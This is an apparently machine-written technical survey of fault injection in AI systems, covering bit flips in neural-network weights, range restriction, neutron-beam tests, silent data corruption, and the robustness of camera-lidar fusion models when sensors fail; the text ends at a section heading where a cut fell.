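# Fault injection and simulated sensor failure in AI systems, with fallback and self-healing

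## Faults, fallback and self-healing: the basic ideas

Fault injection is deliberately breaking part of a system to measure how the rest behaves. An engineer might flip one bit in the memory of a neural network, black out a camera on a simulated car, or make an external tool return an error to the language model that relies on it. Fault injection is closely tied to two design ideas, fallback and self-healing. Fallback is what a system does once its normal mode is no longer trustworthy. In self-healing, the system restores its own lost performance. Most of the vocabulary is older than modern AI and comes from work on keeping computers dependable when parts wear out and radiation disturbs memory chips.

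Faults are harder to detect in machine learning systems because a trained model produces an output for almost any input, including a black image, and makes some mistakes even when nothing is broken. A fault therefore often makes the output somewhat worse instead of causing a crash.

### Fault, error and failure

Suppose mud covers the front camera of a self-driving car. The mud is the fault. The car's software uses the camera images to build an internal list of the objects around it, and that list now lacks a pedestrian crossing the road. The incomplete list is the error. The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian, and the collision is the failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave these three words the meanings that engineers still use. A failure is a departure from correct service at the system's boundary,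 an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. A black image is a failure to the camera's manufacturer but an external fault to the object detector's developers. Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one component as a fault for any component that receives its service.

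The chain can also stop before the fault causes a failure. If the car also has a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, its sensor fusion (the software that combines several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings) may keep the pedestrian on the list. Or the street may be empty, so the missing part of the picture doesn't matter. A system can therefore run for a long time with a fault and appear to work normally.

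Faults differ in how long they last. A dead camera is a permanent fault. A stray particle that flips a memory bit once causes a transient fault, and a loose connector that cuts the picture in bursts causes an intermittent one. Retrying can fix a transient fault but not a permanent one. Faults also differ in where they enter the system. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of hardware faults, distinguishes faults in the input data (broken sensors, noise, deliberate attacks), the software and the hardware.

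A silent failure is a wrong output that raises no error signal. Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call a wrong output without a warning "unsignaled". Writing on AI hardware mostly uses "silent" in the first sense, as in "silent data corruption".

### How a fault-injection campaign works

A campaign is a planned series of injections. It starts with a fault model, which lists the faults to inject and the place, size, duration and frequency of each. For the muddy camera, the fault model might be an opaque patch over 30% of the front image, at a random position, for one to ten seconds, once per trip. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* that two simple models dominate for chips. The stuck-at fault ties a bit permanently to 0 or 1, and the bit flip changes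 a stored bit until something overwrites it. They add that neither model covers the newer ways very small circuits fail, such as signal delays.

Next, the engineers record a run of the system without any fault, called a golden run. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), for instance, compares each faulty run only with the golden run for the same input image, because the model makes mistakes even without faults. If a classifier labels a truck as a bus both with and without the fault, the fault did not cause the mistake. A driving simulator may need several golden runs of the same scene, because two fault-free drives can differ by chance.

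Engineers then inject the faults, usually one per run, so that any difference has only one possible cause. As a result, the campaign gives no information about faults in combination. Trying every possible fault is rarely feasible, because the number of cases is the number of places times the number of bits times the number of inputs, so engineers test a sample. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that flipping the same bit can do great harm to one stored number and hardly any to another. It sorts the numbers in each layer of a network into ranges where a flip has a similar effect, and injects more faults into the ranges that are common and hard to estimate. This cut the number of injections by a factor of up to 72 compared with an earlier sampling method. On one network small enough for an exhaustive campaign on 5,000 inputs, its estimates also came closer to the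 true rates.

After each run, engineers compare the result with the golden run and classify the fault. A fault is masked if the output does not change, detected if the system raises an alarm or corrects the error, and silent if the output is wrong and the system raises no alarm. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a neural-network chip for satellites, uses 100,000 simulated injections per scenario and four similar classes: no effect, detected and corrected, hang, and incorrect result. The great majority of the faults had no effect. A hang is often less serious than an incorrect result. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study that fired electromagnetic pulses at a real accelerator, treats hangs and runtime errors as the lesser problem because the host computer can detect them, whereas it has no sign that a number the accelerator returns is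 corrupt.

The fourth usual class, catastrophic, is based on consequences rather than detection. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. The missed pedestrian is both silent and catastrophic, so a campaign that records outcomes in a single column needs a rule for which label takes precedence.

The share of faults in each class also depends on the chosen thresholds. *Silent Blindness* (2026) examines faults in malware detectors that run in hardware. It counts a fault as silent if it changes both the share of malware caught and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. By that definition, 72.3% of the faults in tree-based detectors and 68.4% of those in rule-based ones were silent. A fault counts as critical if it lowers the share of malware caught by at least five points, so a fault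 that lowers it by two points belongs to neither class. A silent fault can still change individual verdicts, as long as the changes cancel out in the average.

### From circuit boards to live services

In the 1970s engineers injected faults by shorting connections on circuit boards and observing the effects. By 1997 they had more methods. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes probes that force a signal onto a chip's pins, heavy-ion radiation and electromagnetic fields that disturb the chip's interior, and programs that overwrite registers or memory while the machine runs. In one comparison in the survey, on a fault-tolerant computer from Vienna called MARS, the injection method strongly affected which error checks were tested. Pin probes mainly exercised the checks outside the processor, while radiation and electromagnetic interference were better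 at exercising the checks in software.

Research on neural networks faces the same trade-off between cost and realism. According to Ruospo and colleagues, injecting faults into a software model of the network is cheap and fast but the least realistic method, while exposing the finished hardware to a neutron beam is the most realistic and the most expensive. Detailed simulation of the circuit falls between the two, and a single inference by a seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes to simulate this way.

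Internet companies applied the method to live services. Netflix had for years run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned this practice into an experimental discipline. Engineers pick a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of video streams that users start each second. They predict that it will stay the same, inject a realistic event for one group of users but not for a control group, and look for a difference between the groups. For example, the paper proposes failing every request to the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, for a small percentage of users. If the system is well designed, those viewers should start their film from the beginning and the number of streams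 should hardly change.

The control group serves as the golden run, and real traffic replaces the simulated workload. This removes much of the doubt about realism, but it is only suitable when a bad result would be tolerable. It is tolerable for a viewer to lose their place in a film, but a car with a deliberately blinded camera could kill someone on a public road, which is a strong reason to run such tests in a simulator or on a closed track. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has since applied the approach to agents, language models that act in several steps by calling external tools, also in a test environment.

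### What a campaign can and cannot prove

One failure proves that a weakness exists, but proving that none exists is much harder. A test without failures gives only a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose that 3,000 independent injections cause no failure. If the true failure rate per injection were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is the 95% upper bound, so the result is compatible with one failure in every thousand faults. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a failure, the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

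The formula depends on the injections being independent. If the 3,000 injections all took place in the same ten street scenes, they contain much less information than the formula assumes. When failures do occur, the precision of the estimate still depends on sample size. In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024), a sample of about 16,000 faults, with a 1% margin of error, could replace a full list of 1.9 million, but a smaller sample with a 5% margin gave unreliable results.

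The bound is also a rate per injected fault, not per hour or per mile. Hsueh and colleagues pointed out that injection cannot yield a mean time between failures, because the experimenter decides how often the faults occur. Converting 0.1% per blocked lens into a risk per year requires field data on how often lenses get blocked.

The biggest limitation, in my reading of this literature's own caveats, would be the fault model.

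The 0.1% holds only for the kinds of fault that the engineers sampled, so it is of little use if real faults look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a graphics processor that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up only a minority of the bit-flip patterns it produced, yet they are the standard model in software studies. Bires and colleagues also use this model and state that they do not test whether it is realistic. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty processors in the training of language models, warns that arbitrary bit-flip patterns would give misleading results.

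### Fallback: detect, decide, act

A fallback has three steps: the system detects that something is wrong, decides what to do about it, and acts. Detection is done by a monitor, a component that checks whether the main system's inputs or outputs are still trustworthy. With the muddy lens, the monitor might measure the sharpness of the image or compare the camera with the lidar. The decision follows a switching rule, which sets when the backup takes over and when it hands control back. The action may be to switch to the backup, ask a person, slow down or stop. For an automated vehicle, the minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping is not always possible or safe, since an aircraft cannot stop in flight and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

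A simple formula gives the risk that remains:

residual risk = P(main system fails) × [P(monitor misses) + P(monitor detects) × P(backup fails)]

In an invented example, the main system fails on one trip in a thousand (0.001), the monitor misses 5% of these failures, and the backup fails in 1% of the cases in which it takes over. The whole system then fails at a rate of 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about six trips in 100,000, compared with 100 without a fallback. Five of the six come from failures that the monitor missed. A perfect backup would therefore reduce the figure only to five, while halving the misses would reduce it to about three and a half.

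The formula assumes that the backup does not fail for the same reason as the main system. If both depend on the muddy camera, the backup might fail in half of the cases in which it takes over, and the residual risk rises to about 0.0005, nearly nine times as much. Avižienis and colleagues call such failures common-mode failures. The formula should therefore use the backup's failure rate when the main system has just failed, rather than its rate on ordinary days.

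The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects the main system on 1% of good trips, and the backup still fails 1% of the times it takes over, this adds about 0.0001 to the risk, which is more than the total residual risk in the first calculation. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make a system less safe, unless the backup is very good.

### Self-healing

Avižienis and colleagues list "self-healing" as a synonym for fault tolerance. For AI systems, it is more useful to define the term narrowly, as a loop in which the system monitors its own performance, diagnoses the cause of a loss, makes a correction and tests the result, without a person choosing the correction. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar loop for engineers who remove faults by hand. The engineers verify, diagnose and correct, then verify again because a correction can introduce new faults.

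Self-healing differs from fallback in that it changes the system itself. When the car with the muddy lens slows down and relies on its lidar, its model doesn't change, so once someone wipes the lens the car is back in the state its engineers tested. A self-healing car might instead adjust its object detector to blurred images while driving, for example through test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model's parameters using unlabelled incoming data. The adjusted detector may work better through mud, but it may also have become worse on clear images, and without labels there is no direct way to tell. The test at the end of the loop therefore needs an independent reference, such as a stored set of scenes with known answers.

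The change also limits the evidence from earlier campaigns, because three thousand clean injections into the old model support a bound only for that model. To claim the same 0.1% bound after an update, a team has to repeat the injections or show that the update could not have altered the response to those faults.

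## Flipping bits inside a neural network

The smallest fault that engineers inject into an AI system is one wrong bit in one number. A neural network works mainly with two kinds of number, weights and activations. Weights are the values it learned in training. They stay in memory while the model is in use, so a flipped bit in a stored weight can distort every prediction until someone reloads the model. Activations are the intermediate results that each neuron passes to the next layer. The chip recomputes them for every input, so a transient flip in an activation affects only one prediction.

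A bit can flip when a neutron from cosmic radiation briefly disturbs a transistor, and wear or a manufacturing defect can leave a bit permanently stuck. Many chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flip. ECC does not cover the arithmetic circuits, so a multiplication can give a wrong result even when the numbers read from memory are correct.

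### What one flip does to the number 0.5

Standard 32-bit floating point splits a number into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a mantissa of zero. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. If the lowest mantissa bit flips, the weight changes by 2^−24, about 0.00000006.

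For a weight of 0.5, 31 of the 32 possible flips are mild, leaving a value between −0.5 and 1. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1. The six exponent bits between the highest and lowest are all 1, so flipping any of them makes the weight smaller. Flipping a mantissa bit raises the weight to 0.75 at most.

A neuron typically adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a classifier's answer depends only on which final score is highest, so a change of this size rarely matters. But a weight of 10^38 makes its product far larger than every other term in the sum, and the following layers spread the error. The network may still answer correctly if that product is negative, because the common activation function ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, just sets that neuron's output to zero.

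Most trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit is extremely dangerous, but it is only one of 32, or about 3%. Activations are often larger, which makes other bits dangerous too. For example, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 shrinks 0.5 to about 0.000008 but turns 3 into 196,608, which is why Bires and colleagues sort numbers into ranges before sampling.

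The number format changes the picture again. The table applies the same calculation to 0.5 in five formats.

| Format | Most damaging flip turns 0.5 into | Lowest bit changes it by |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 (8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits) | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.004 |
| 16-bit floating point (5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits) | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
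| 32-bit fixed point (21 integer bits, 10 fraction bits) | about 1,050,000 | 0.001 |
| 8-bit integer scaled to the range −1 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.008 |

Language models commonly use bfloat16, which has the same exponent bits as the 32-bit format, so a flip can cause an error about as large. It has half as many bits in total, so the dangerous exponent bit makes up a larger share. In fixed point, the largest possible error is smaller, but many more bits are harmful, since a flip in any of the top eleven integer bits adds more than 1,000. An 8-bit integer stays within its narrow range whichever bit flips. A failure rate measured in one format is therefore a poor guide to another.

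### Four levels of injection

Injection tools differ in how close to the hardware they place the fault. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) compares them by cost, precision and time.

The tools that need the fewest resources corrupt the network in software. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool of the same name that copies the graph of operations in a model built with Google's TensorFlow framework. Each copied operation does its normal calculation and can then corrupt the result. PyTorchFI does a similar job for the PyTorch framework. These tools handle large networks and show which layers are sensitive, but they contain no model of the chip, so in the terms of the previous section they inject errors rather than faults. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* makes the same distinction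 between a fault model and an error model, and notes that some studies leave out the link between the two.

A second group of tools simulates the circuit itself, which lets an engineer inject faults into a register or a scheduler that no program variable represents. However, evaluating a single configuration of matrix multiplication this way would take about 480,000 hours, or 55 years on one machine, according to *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022). The simulated-hardware studies in the 2021 comparison therefore stopped at networks of six or seven layers.

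Injecting faults on the real chip falls between these two. NVBitFI, a tool for Nvidia's graphics processors, alters the results of individual machine instructions while the program runs. It is fast enough for full-size networks, but it can only reach the parts of the chip that a program can address.

A particle beam also strikes the parts of a device that no tool can reach. But the engineer sees only the final output and can't tell where the particle hit. Ruospo and colleagues also note that irradiated devices are often of little use afterward.

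### Finding the bits that matter

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, injected randomly chosen stuck-at faults into the weights of two image networks, a small classifier of handwritten digits called LeNet and an object detector called Tiny YOLO. The largest LeNet layer has 3.2 million weights. With 32 bits per weight and two possible stuck values per bit, that layer has 205 million possible faults. Testing them all on 37 images, at 47 milliseconds per image, would take more than eleven years. The team instead drew about 9,600 faults at random from that layer, enough for a 1% margin of error. By the same arithmetic, testing those takes less than five hours.

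The team counted a fault in LeNet as unsafe if it changed the top answer or moved that answer's confidence by more than 5%, and used a similar rule for the detector's objects and their positions. Every unsafe fault in either network was in an exponent bit. Faults in the sign and mantissa bits had little or no effect, as the 0.5 example would suggest.

The 1% margin of error accounts for which faults were sampled but not which images, and the fault-injection tests on the detector used only seven photographs. One of them, a crowded scene with several horses, produced clearly more unsafe faults than the others, and in one faulty run the detector reported a single sheep. A different set of seven photographs could easily have given a different rate of unsafe faults.

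A random campaign estimates how often flips cause harm but doesn't identify the harmful bits, which a designer needs to know to protect only those. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a guided search to find them. The search relies on most operations in these networks roughly preserving order, meaning that a larger input error gives a larger output error. Each number should then have a boundary, with harmful flips above it and harmless ones below.

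BinFI looks for that boundary by repeated halving. It treats the 0 bits and the 1 bits of a number separately, because flipping a 0 adds to the value and flipping a 1 subtracts from it. It flips the middle bit of the group and runs the network. If the output is wrong, BinFI assumes that all higher bits are harmful too and tests a lower bit. If the output is still correct, it tests a higher one. This takes about six runs per 32-bit number instead of 31. For AlexNet, an image classifier, it cut the total from 1,111,970 injections to 217,562.

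The team compared BinFI with exhaustive injection on ten inputs per network. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical. Random injection with the same number of trials found about 19%. Even with as many trials as the exhaustive campaign, random injection found less than 65%, because independent draws hit some bits repeatedly and miss others. This result matches the theoretical share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

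The campaign also shows how much the number format matters. In Nvidia's Dave network, which steers a car from camera images, 53% of the flips moved the steering angle by more than 5 degrees and 41% moved it by more than 60 degrees. These rates are far above the 3% from the floating-point example, probably mainly because the team used a fixed-point format with 21 integer bits. The task may also contribute, since a steering angle is a continuous output and any large disturbance shows up in it.

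On a version of AlexNet with a normalisation step that breaks the order-preserving pattern, only 76% of the bits BinFI flagged were critical. For VGG16, a larger image classifier, Chen and colleagues could check only the first 100 values of each chosen operation, because exhaustive injection into one operation for one image would have taken more than 276,000 hours. BinFI also works on activations, which change with every image, so the critical bits it finds for one image may not be critical for the next. Chen and colleagues recommend random injection when only the overall failure rate matters, because it gives nearly the same answer with fewer trials.

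*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far a neuron's value would have to move before the network changes its answer, instead of flipping bits and watching the output. In its small worked example, a drop in the value changes the answer only if it exceeds 5.39, whatever caused the drop.

For a real network, the method first adds a large test error to a neuron and uses the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change, to see whether the neuron can affect the answer. This step let the team skip up to 48% of the neurons. For the rest, the method searches over positive and negative errors to find the two thresholds. It then calculates the change that flipping each of the 32 bits would cause and compares it with the thresholds, without running the network again.

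DeepVigor's harmful and harmless labels matched the results of fault injection in at least 99.9% of cases, including on images that the analysis had not used. The tests covered six small and medium-sized image classifiers in 32-bit floating point. DeepVigor labeled between 67% and 99% of the faults harmless, depending on the layer. It needed about nine forward runs per neuron instead of 32, or 3.5 times fewer. The real reduction is probably somewhat smaller because this count leaves out the backward runs in the gradient step. DeepVigor's main advantage over BinFI is that its thresholds apply to errors of any size, not just to single bit flips.

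Both methods still assume that only one number is wrong at a time. Their results, like those of any fault-injection campaign, hold only for the model tested. The rates also do not apply to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip, since chosen flips can do far more harm than random ones.

### Range restriction

If the dangerous flips are those that produce absurdly large numbers, limiting the range of values inside a network can protect it. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that does this.

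Before deployment, Ranger runs the network on about 20% of the training data and records the largest activation in each layer. It then adds a step that cuts any larger value down to that maximum. Ranger applies the same limit to the pooling operation that follows an activation layer, because pooling only selects or averages existing values and its output can't legitimately exceed their maximum. Suppose the first activation layer never exceeds 10, the second never exceeds 1,000, and a fault in the pooling operation between them turns a 2 into 1,026. Limiting only the activation layers would let 1,000 through. Limiting the pooling output as well cuts the value to 10, which reduces the error from 1,024 to 8.

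In tests with single bit flips in fixed-point numbers, Ranger reduced the average share of faults that led to a wrong label from 14.92% to 0.44% across six image classifiers. For a steering network from Comma.ai, the share of faults that caused errors fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. None of the eight networks lost accuracy on fault-free inputs. Values rarely exceed Ranger's limits without a fault, and in VGG16 they did so in only 5 of 50,000 unseen cases. Ranger added 0.53% to the number of calculations and about 2% to the measured running time. Running three copies of the network and taking a vote would catch every such fault, but would add 200% to the computation.

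The Dave steering network benefited much less, with failures falling from 20.42% to 7.35%. Its last step computes the steering angle with a function that magnifies small deviations, including the errors that remained after clipping. In a retrained version of Dave, tightening the limits to cut off the top 0.1% of activation values as well reduced the failure rate from 22.54% to 2.9%, but it also made steering less accurate. Chen and colleagues call this loss marginal, and the average steering error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. However, the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41%, from 6.07 to 8.57. The tighter limit seems to have made steering considerably worse on some frames without faults, which is a serious drawback because faults are rare.

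Clipping cannot catch a wrong value inside the normal range. If a flip turns 2 into 9 in a layer with a limit of 10, the 9 passes. Clipping also doesn't help in the last layer, where the numbers determine the answer directly. The tests excluded that layer, faults in the chip's control logic, and memory faults, on the assumption that ECC handles those in memory. Clipping on its own raises no alarm, so a chip with a permanent defect could trigger it on every image without anyone noticing, unless the engineers also count how often it happens.

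### Injected faults compared with a neutron beam

The campaigns above mostly flip one bit in one number. To test whether real radiation does the same, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues placed two Nvidia graphics processor models in neutron beams in Britain and the United States while they ran object detectors and an image classifier. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. The team kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would hardly ever disturb the same run. The total exposure corresponded to more than 380,000 years of normal operation.

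A single particle usually corrupted several results of a matrix multiplication. Graphics processors run parallel threads in groups of 32, and a particle that hits the circuit managing a group can corrupt the work of all 32. The worst error pattern for a neural network was a rectangular block of wrong numbers.

The team then tried to reproduce these errors on the newer processor by injecting 2,000 faults of each of four kinds into the object detector YOLOv3: a single flipped bit, a single random value, random values across a whole thread group, and zeros across a whole thread group. With all four kinds combined, the share of faults that changed the detected objects was very close to the share of beam errors that did. That share was 8.66 times as high as with single-bit flips alone in 32-bit floating point, and 3.53 times as high in 16-bit.

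The close match calls for some caution because the team injected faults into video frames in which the beam had already caused serious errors. It also used the four kinds of fault in equal numbers, although nothing suggests that real particles cause them equally often. The ratio of serious errors between the kinds is more reliable, because all four were injected into the same frames. It suggests that single-bit campaigns on graphics processors can understate serious errors several times over.

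Chen and colleagues tested Ranger with two to five simultaneous flips, and wrong labels fell from 47.55% to 0.87%. But those flips hit randomly chosen, unconnected values. A block of 32 plausible but wrong numbers is a harder case for Ranger because none of them has to exceed its limit.

The beam results are also a reason not to rely on ECC alone. With ECC on, the share of silent errors that changed the detection rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1, an older detector, because ECC mostly removed errors that the network would have tolerated anyway. The paper's figures for the total reduction in silent errors are hard to reconcile. One passage gives 21% for this network, which, combined with the rise from 8% to 61%, would mean about six times as many serious errors with ECC on. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues do not claim this. Their more cautious conclusion, that ECC doesn't reduce serious errors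 in proportion, is more reliable than any of the individual percentages. ECC also increased crashes by up to 30%, since it stops the program when it finds a double flip that it can't repair. This may be a good trade for safety, because a crash is easier to notice than a silent error.

### Silent data corruption in data centres

Operators of large data centres have found that some processors miscalculate because of defects rather than radiation. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files to a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The program treated the result as a file size of zero and kept running. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers estimated that they had a few such cores per several thousand machines.

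Defective processor cores fit neither of the standard fault models, random bit flips and permanently stuck bits in a weight. A defective core makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, unlike a random flip, but it may fail only for certain instructions and data, unlike a stuck bit. A campaign of random flips could therefore give a reassuring result for a model that later runs on a defective core.

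Such errors have longer to take effect during training, because each step builds on the weights from the one before. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model training on healthy machines with the same training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. Within a single step, most deviations were small. Over longer runs, the models drifted towards different weights, and on some machines the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, suddenly jumped.

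An engineer would probably notice a jump in the loss, but the slow drift is much harder to see. The researchers could measure it only because they ran the same calculations on a healthy machine, in effect a golden run. A company that trains a large model once has no such run to compare with.

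## Removing a camera or lidar from a driving model

Losing a camera or lidar removes a large part of a driving model's input, whereas a flipped bit corrupts only one number. Having both sensors helps only if the model can still work with the one that remains. Several well-known camera-lidar models detect no objects once the lidar fails, even with all cameras working.

### How a fusion model represents the scene

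Most of the tests concern 3D object detection. The model takes camera images and a lidar point cloud (a list of measured points in space) and estimates the type, position, size and heading of each nearby object. Camera images show colour and texture, which help distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but they give distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance precisely, but its points are sparse.

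Many fusion models combine camera and lidar data on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. One network turns the lidar points into features, a list of numbers for each grid cell. Another extracts features from the images, and the model uses each camera's known position and angle to place them in the scene. A final network, the decoder, takes both sets of features and outputs the detected objects. Engineers call this deep fusion. In late fusion, a camera detector and a lidar detector each produce their own list of objects, and a separate program merges the lists. Late fusion handles the loss of a sensor better, but it has more components to maintain, and they are harder to train together.

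A deep fusion model that always receives both inputs during training is unlikely to learn to locate objects from images alone, because the lidar gives their position more precisely. Some designs also use lidar features to choose which parts of the images to read, so without lidar the image features never reach the output.

### Simulating sensor faults on recorded data

Researchers usually test this by altering recordings of real drives. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that adds faults collected from real vehicles to any camera-lidar recording. The correct answers stay the same because a sensor fault doesn't change the objects on the road.

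| Fault | Possible cause | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Damaged or covered camera | Remove one camera's images, or all except the front camera's |
| Muddy lens | Dirt | Paste photographed mud spots onto the images |
| Lost lidar points | Broken lidar, narrow field of view, poorly reflecting objects | Delete all points, those outside a given angle, or those on about half of the objects |
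| Frozen frame | Unstable computer, overloaded cable | Repeat the previous frame in half of all frames |
| Misalignment | Vibration, loose mounting | Rotate the camera's recorded position by up to 5 degrees and shift it by a few centimetres at most |

The rotation matters far more than the shift. A 5-degree error moves the lidar points of an object 50 metres away by more than 4 metres, enough to match a pedestrian's points with the image of a parked car.

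A delay differs from a frozen frame because every image still arrives, but late. One could simulate a delay by pairing each lidar scan with a camera image from half a second earlier. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Frozen frames are the only timing fault the toolkit covers, so its results don't show how a model handles a constant delay.

### Accuracy with one sensor missing

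Yu and colleagues applied the toolkit to two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The nuScenes car has one lidar and six cameras with a combined 360-degree view. The main nuScenes score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and drops when a model misses objects or reports false ones. It averages over ten object types and four limits on how far a detection may be from the real object, from 0.5 to 4 metres.

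TransFusion, a camera-lidar model, scored 66.9 on clean data and 0 without lidar points. The other two fusion models in that test also scored 0. The models reported no objects, as they would on an empty road, so the failure is silent unless a monitor detects that the lidar data are missing. Losing every camera except the front one lowered TransFusion's score only to 64.4.

When the lidar partly failed, TransFusion's score fell roughly in proportion to the lidar data lost, even though the cameras still covered the whole scene. It kept 30% of its score when the lidar covered a third of the full circle around the vehicle, 52% when about half of the objects had no lidar points, and 50% when half of the lidar frames were frozen. TransFusion seems to have found objects almost only where it had current lidar points.

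TransFusion coped so well with camera faults because it relied little on its cameras. According to the 2022 version of the paper, adding them had improved it by only 1.5 points on a related score. MVX-Net, which relied more on its cameras, fell from 61.0 to 17.5 with only the front camera left. A model can therefore look robust to losing a sensor because it made little use of that sensor.

Yu and colleagues propose a stricter test. With both sensors working, a fusion model should clearly beat any single-sensor model. When it loses one sensor, it should do no worse than a model built for the remaining sensor alone. In the 2022 version of their paper, they argue that developers should replace a model that fails either requirement with two separate networks and late fusion.

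*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports scores with the entire lidar or all six cameras removed, so this test can be applied to more models. The single-sensor baselines are DETR3D, which uses only cameras, and CenterPoint, which uses only lidar.

| Model | Both sensors (mAP) | Lidar lost | All cameras lost | Meets the criterion after a loss? |
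|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | – | 34.9 | – | Yardstick |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | – | – | 56.2 | Yardstick |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | Only without cameras |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 | No |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | Yes, barely without lidar |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 | Yes |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | Yes |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | Yes |

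The four models that pass both ways were all designed or trained for missing sensors. But DETR3D is an easy baseline to beat. Two other camera-only models, PETR and BEVFormer, scored 41.9 and 44.0 on the rainy scenes in nuScenes. Those scores aren't directly comparable with results on the full set, but they suggest that some of the passes would become failures against a stronger camera-only model. A fairer comparison would retrain each fusion model's own camera network as a stand-alone detector.

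### Faults in both sensors at once

Yu and colleagues injected only one fault at a time. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tests combinations of faults. It applies 16 kinds of fault or bad weather to nuScenes, each at three levels of severity, and tests six object detectors and four models that draw road maps. At the highest level, it blanks five of the six cameras or removes 20 of the lidar's 32 beams, so it never removes all the cameras or the whole lidar.

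For detectors, the result is the share of the clean nuScenes detection score that the model keeps, averaged over the three levels. The nuScenes score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. CMT kept 72% with missing cameras, 65% with missing lidar beams and 48% with both faults, close to the 47% (0.72 × 0.65) expected if the two losses were independent. CMT also had the best average over all 16 conditions, at 67%, although Is-Fusion was more accurate on clean data.

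The absolute numbers are hard to trust. TransFusion kept only 72% of its score in *MSC-Bench* with two, four or five cameras missing, but 98% in Yu and colleagues' test with five missing. Hao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their results for the detector BEVFusion are also odd. It kept 64% of its score with missing cameras, 30% with missing lidar beams, and 30% with both. A camera fault that lowers the score by about a third on its own should probably lower it further when the lidar is only partly broken. The ranking of the models may still hold, but I would not use the percentages to predict how much accuracy a particular car would lose.

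Losing camera images can hurt a driving model more than losing lidar data. GeMap, which draws road maps, kept 89% of its score with missing lidar beams but only 46% with missing cameras, perhaps because painted lane markings are easier to see in an image. In *HGeo-TopoMap* (2026), which builds road maps from several cameras, losing the front view hurt performance most. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar. Camera disturbances hurt them much more than radar disturbances did, because the models relied mainly on the cameras and partly filtered out unreliable radar data.

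### Dropping sensors during training

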